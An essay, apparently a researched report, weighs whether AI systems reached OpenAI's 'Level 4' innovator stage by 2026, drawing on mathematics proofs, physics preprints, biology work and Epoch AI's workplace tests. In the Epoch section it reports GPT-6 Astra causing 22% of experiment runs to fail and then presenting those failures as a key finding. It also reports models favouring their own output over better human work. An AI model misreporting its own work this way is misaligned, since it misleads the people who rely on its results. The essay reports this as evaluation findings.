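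In laboratory science, people have had to do more of the work. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI models trained on DNA had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers chose a well-studied virus as the template, trained the models further on its relatives, and filtered the output. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame the resistance of three strains of bacteria to the original virus. The AI invented the sequences, but it did not decide what to make or explain why most of the designs failed.

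Robin, a system from the research group FutureHouse, took on more of the reasoning in a project published in May 2025. Asked to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, it suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It then proposed drugs to test, analysed the results, and picked out ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. People carried out the experiments. They used cells in a dish, so the results don't show that the drug would help patients.

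### The record so far

| Case | Who chose the problem | Where the main ideas came from | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 728, January 2026 | Two hobbyists, from Bloom's list | GPT-5.2 Pro | Proof-checking software and a search for earlier solutions |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | OpenAI, as one of a set of Erdős problems | The model, using existing number theory | Outside mathematicians |
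| HAWK, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude, building on a known link between symmetry and attack | Tests on generated keys |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI, after rumours of others' progress | Two mathematicians' strategy, completed by AI agents | Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company's model | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Claude, with Alpöge's guidance | Lean and several independent checkers |
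| Minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | Three computer scientists | AI | The three researchers |
| Virus genomes, September 2025 | Researchers | AI designs based on a known virus | Laboratory tests |
| Ripasudil, May 2025 | Researchers | Robin | Tests on cells in a dish |

Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" came true. On a modest reading, the solution to Problem 728 fulfilled it four days into the year. The unit distance result met a much more demanding standard in May. OpenAI's later forecast of "very small discoveries" was far too cautious.

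Altman's hope that GPT-6 might "really do" new science also held up fairly well, at least in mathematics. On 1 August, about a month before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credited it with ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems, Quanta Magazine reported. But the Navier–Stokes proof needed a stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

His offhand remark in May 2025 about "very large scientific discoveries" is harder to judge. It was right if mathematics counts as science. The virus genomes and the ripasudil work are real advances, but neither is comparable to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and both date from 2025.

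## Has Level 4 been reached?

OpenAI does not appear to have declared that it has reached Level 4. Whether AI has reached it depends on how the level is interpreted. AI clearly helps people invent things, and it has originated important results in mathematics, but the evidence that it can work like Altman's scientist is much weaker.

### The "AGI era" is a different claim

Altman, Brockman, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, seem to have made no public statement about reaching Level 4, though they have had good occasions to make one. On its *Milestone* page, OpenAI describes the unit distance result as "marking a milestone in AI-driven mathematics" without mentioning a level. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter Latent Space, Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, but that was a separate goal from Level 4.

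Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", from the same launch, comes closest to a declaration, but it concerns AGI rather than Level 4, and he hedged it heavily. Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a fuller account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That is a little harsh on Brockman, who was candid about the vagueness, but a term this vague can't be used to judge whether a system can innovate.

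Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar puzzles, came closest to explicitly denying that Level 4 had been reached. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his view that Astra could make sense of a new environment and pursue goals in it, but that nobody had shown it could invent new concepts or research programmes. Knoop was discussing AGI rather than Level 4, and wrote days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof.

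### Help with inventions

On the assistance reading, AI reached Level 4 some time ago. A typical recent example is the November 2026 work of Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. He was working on an old obstacle to defining the Standard Model (the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity) on a grid of points in space and time. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Craig supplied a strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", but GPT-6 Astra's contribution was still aid in almost exactly the sense of OpenAI's document.

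The assistance reading is too loose, because almost anything meets it. Spreadsheets and electron microscopes also aid in invention. Toubia thought the chatbots of 2024 already did, which would mean that OpenAI had reached Level 4 before it drew up the scale. We could tighten the reading by requiring a contribution that would earn a person co-authorship of a paper. AI would still pass, since Khanna, Putterman and Song credited it with the main ideas of their spanning-tree algorithm.

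### Known tools, new results

The unit distance disproof is a good test of the origination reading because people did very little of the search and experts commented on it in detail. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist at Cambridge, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found it "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, was more restrained. He told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

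These judgements are compatible. Gowers and Litt were praising the result, whereas Bubeck was describing how it was reached, by applying existing number theory to a problem where nobody had used it successfully. The origination reading requires a new innovation, but it can be made from existing ingredients. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was an innovation even though they did not invent the wing, the propeller or the petrol engine.

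A more worrying possibility is that the problem was easier than its reputation suggested. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture and had spent their effort trying to prove it. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that the mathematicians who gathered to study the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Litt thought that the model "got lucky" with a case that experts had missed. A proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed richer new ideas. On this view, AI systems search the literature for opportunities that experts have overlooked, and these will run out.

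But Litt also guessed that such cases were "actually not that rare", and six months later that looks right. The Exponential Time Hypothesis may have been another, since so many researchers took it for granted. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years and it is difficult to see what they could have neglected. Alpöge guided Claude, so this is a less pure example of an AI originating a proof, but the main ideas still came largely from Claude.

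Jacob Tsimerman's explanation of the unit distance result is more convincing than luck. He said AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". A person who reached a new result through unusual patience would count as an innovator, and holding a machine to a different standard seems arbitrary. AI therefore meets the origination reading in mathematics.

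### Who asks the questions

In 2025 many people doubted that AI could ask good questions, however well it answered them. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March that training models to answer known questions would produce excellent students but no Einsteins, because breakthroughs depend on questions that nobody has thought to ask. Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas* reports that Kenneth Stanley, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to the startup Lila Sciences, said that generating creative hypotheses was harder than building agents.

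People still choose the questions. VentureBeat concluded in late November 2026 that people "still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and have to interpret the results. The claim about strategies is too broad, because nobody gave the models a strategy for the unit distance problem or, according to Anthropic, for 3-SAT.

Famous open problems can't show much about this skill, because somebody posed them long ago. The research group Epoch AI has more relevant evidence from testing AI systems on samples of its own work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could generate promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. This is nearly the reverse of what Stanley expected. But promising directions aren't necessarily original, and in Epoch's next round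 of tests, in November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, so Stanley may still be right about the creative part.

Level 4 doesn't require the AI to choose its own topic, so the objection is a much stronger argument against calling these systems independent scientists than against calling them innovators.

### Results that a machine can check

AI has had its biggest successes on problems where a computer can check the answer. Lean can check a proof, for example, and a computer can test whether an attack on a signature scheme works. A 2026 study from AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found that research without such clear targets "remains challenging" for leading agents. Its researchers called the findings tentative and planned to increase their sample. They also doubted that progress on checkable tasks would carry over to AI research in general.

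The pattern has two possible explanations. The models may really be worse at open-ended problems, partly because developers can train them so effectively on tasks that a computer can grade. Or they may be nearly as good at other kinds of science, where it takes longer to find out how good they are.

A preprint on quantum gravity shows why the second explanation is plausible. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted it in November 2026 after working with GPT-6 Astra across roughly 400 million tokens. The 83-page paper proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. According to VentureBeat, Chandrasekaran claims to recover the accepted formula for black hole entropy, among other known results. Lean could check the derivations but not whether nature behaves this way, and other physicists are contesting the work. Even if the theory is right, it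 may take years to get the recognition that the Riemann proof got in a day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, so AI's successes are not confined to pure mathematics. But theoretical physics is still far removed from experimental work.

Epoch's tests support the first explanation. Its staff graded the work by hand, so the results did not take years to arrive, yet the models still did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that depended on judgement. At least some of the gap is therefore a real difference in ability. The discoveries in mathematics still stand, but a system that can prove a great theorem may not be able to explain why a battery fails.

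### Altman's scientist

Under the scientist reading, Level 4 requires a long investigation of something poorly understood. The work on Navier–Stokes is probably the best candidate. The answer was unknown, and 10,000 agents running for 88 hours could put in up to 880,000 hours of work. That is about a century of nonstop work for one agent, more than any person could do in a lifetime. Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August is another candidate, because the model went through 650 failed ideas before it found a partial result.

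The comparison with a scientist also depends on having a precise question. Mathematicians had already stated both problems exactly, and the Navier–Stokes agents started from a strategy that two mathematicians had published. A scientist studying a failing battery has to decide what needs explaining and whether a strange reading is meaningful or caused by something like a loose wire.

#### Epoch's tests of ordinary research

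Epoch's November study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Graders listed the things that good work should contain and scored each model on the share it achieved. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

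In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Hong and colleagues describe a serious error from the October round. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures, which its own setup had caused, as a key finding about the models.

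The study is a limited test of Level 4. Some of the tasks involved graphic design, which many great scientists would be very bad at, and none asked for a major discovery. The scores are also rising fast. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October, and its successor did far better three weeks later, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

Still, Claude kept trying when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis instead of relying on its first attempt. The difference is probably that in mathematics the model could discover that an idea had failed, whereas a weak research plan looks much like a good one until somebody tries it. If that is right, AI already has the persistence Altman described, but only on tasks where it keeps getting feedback that it hasn't finished.

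#### Proofs that teach people little

"Figure it out" also suggests understanding, and several of the new proofs have so far provided little. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved ...* Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

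In another case, people left even more of the reading to machines. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. The question dates from 1979 and is related to P versus NP. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that whether the Lean statements matched the ordinary mathematical ones "was judged only by AI readers".

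This objection does little to weaken the origination reading, because a proof can be new and correct even if it is very hard to read. It matters more for a scientist, whose job is usually to help other people understand something better. But the opacity may be temporary. Within days, Luke Sernau and collaborators rewrote the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Mathematicians understood the unit distance proof well enough to simplify it almost immediately. Altman also did not say that people had to understand what his scientist worked out.

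AI's weaknesses in judgement are a better reason to doubt that Level 4 has been reached. AI has investigated hard problems at great length, but mostly when someone had stated the problem precisely and there was a reliable way to detect failure. It does not yet fully meet the interpretation of Level 4 as an AI scientist.

### Could AI have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more demanding standard, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) presents it as a test of AGI.

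Another Google DeepMind researcher, Zahavy (2026), argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail. The paper starts from Einstein's own account of discovery, in which a scientist leaps from experience to a set of basic assumptions and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy accepts that a language model could do the deduction, but not the leap. The assumptions can't be deduced, because deduction starts from them. Nor could Einstein have inferred them from a pattern in the data, because Newton's theory fitted almost everything and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step and would need something like a physical simulation of the world to ground their ideas.

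The year's major proofs don't refute him, since they are deductive. But "structurally incapable" seems too strong, because Robin made a modest leap from evidence to hypothesis when it proposed that helping cells clear waste might treat a form of blindness. AI has not shown that it can make a leap as large as Einstein's.

No wording of Level 4 requires a discovery on the scale of Einstein's. "Aid in invention" and "come up with new innovations" would both cover a better battery, and even Altman's description of a scientist only requires working out something that is not well understood. Nearly every human scientist would fail the Einstein Test, including most Nobel Prize winners, so a system that fails it could still be an innovator.

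The test is slightly easier than it sounds, because some of the hardest ideas behind general relativity were already in print by 1911. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out a geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s. General relativity was itself partly a brilliant use of existing tools, which weakens the case for dismissing the unit distance proof on those grounds. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the system might fail because it had too little training data.

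### Ten thousand agents and Level 5

The Navier–Stokes effort used more agents than most research institutes have employees, and it divided the work among separate groups that shared their best ideas. It may therefore already have been Level 5, AI that can do the work of an organization.

It did resemble an organization, but OpenAI's staff were running it. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis in August was smaller but is a closer match, because the model coordinated its copies itself. However, the copies only did mathematics, while an ordinary organization also has to find customers, hire people, keep its accounts and notice when a project has become pointless. Systems that can't yet meet Epoch's standard for individual employees are unlikely to manage all of that, however many work together.

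These efforts make the order of the top two levels look doubtful. OpenAI put Innovators before Organizations, which suggests that AI would learn to make discoveries before it learned to run a large group. But the Navier–Stokes discovery was made by a large group of agents. If future breakthroughs also need thousands of agents, AI may have to become good at organizing research before it can do what Altman expected of a single scientist.
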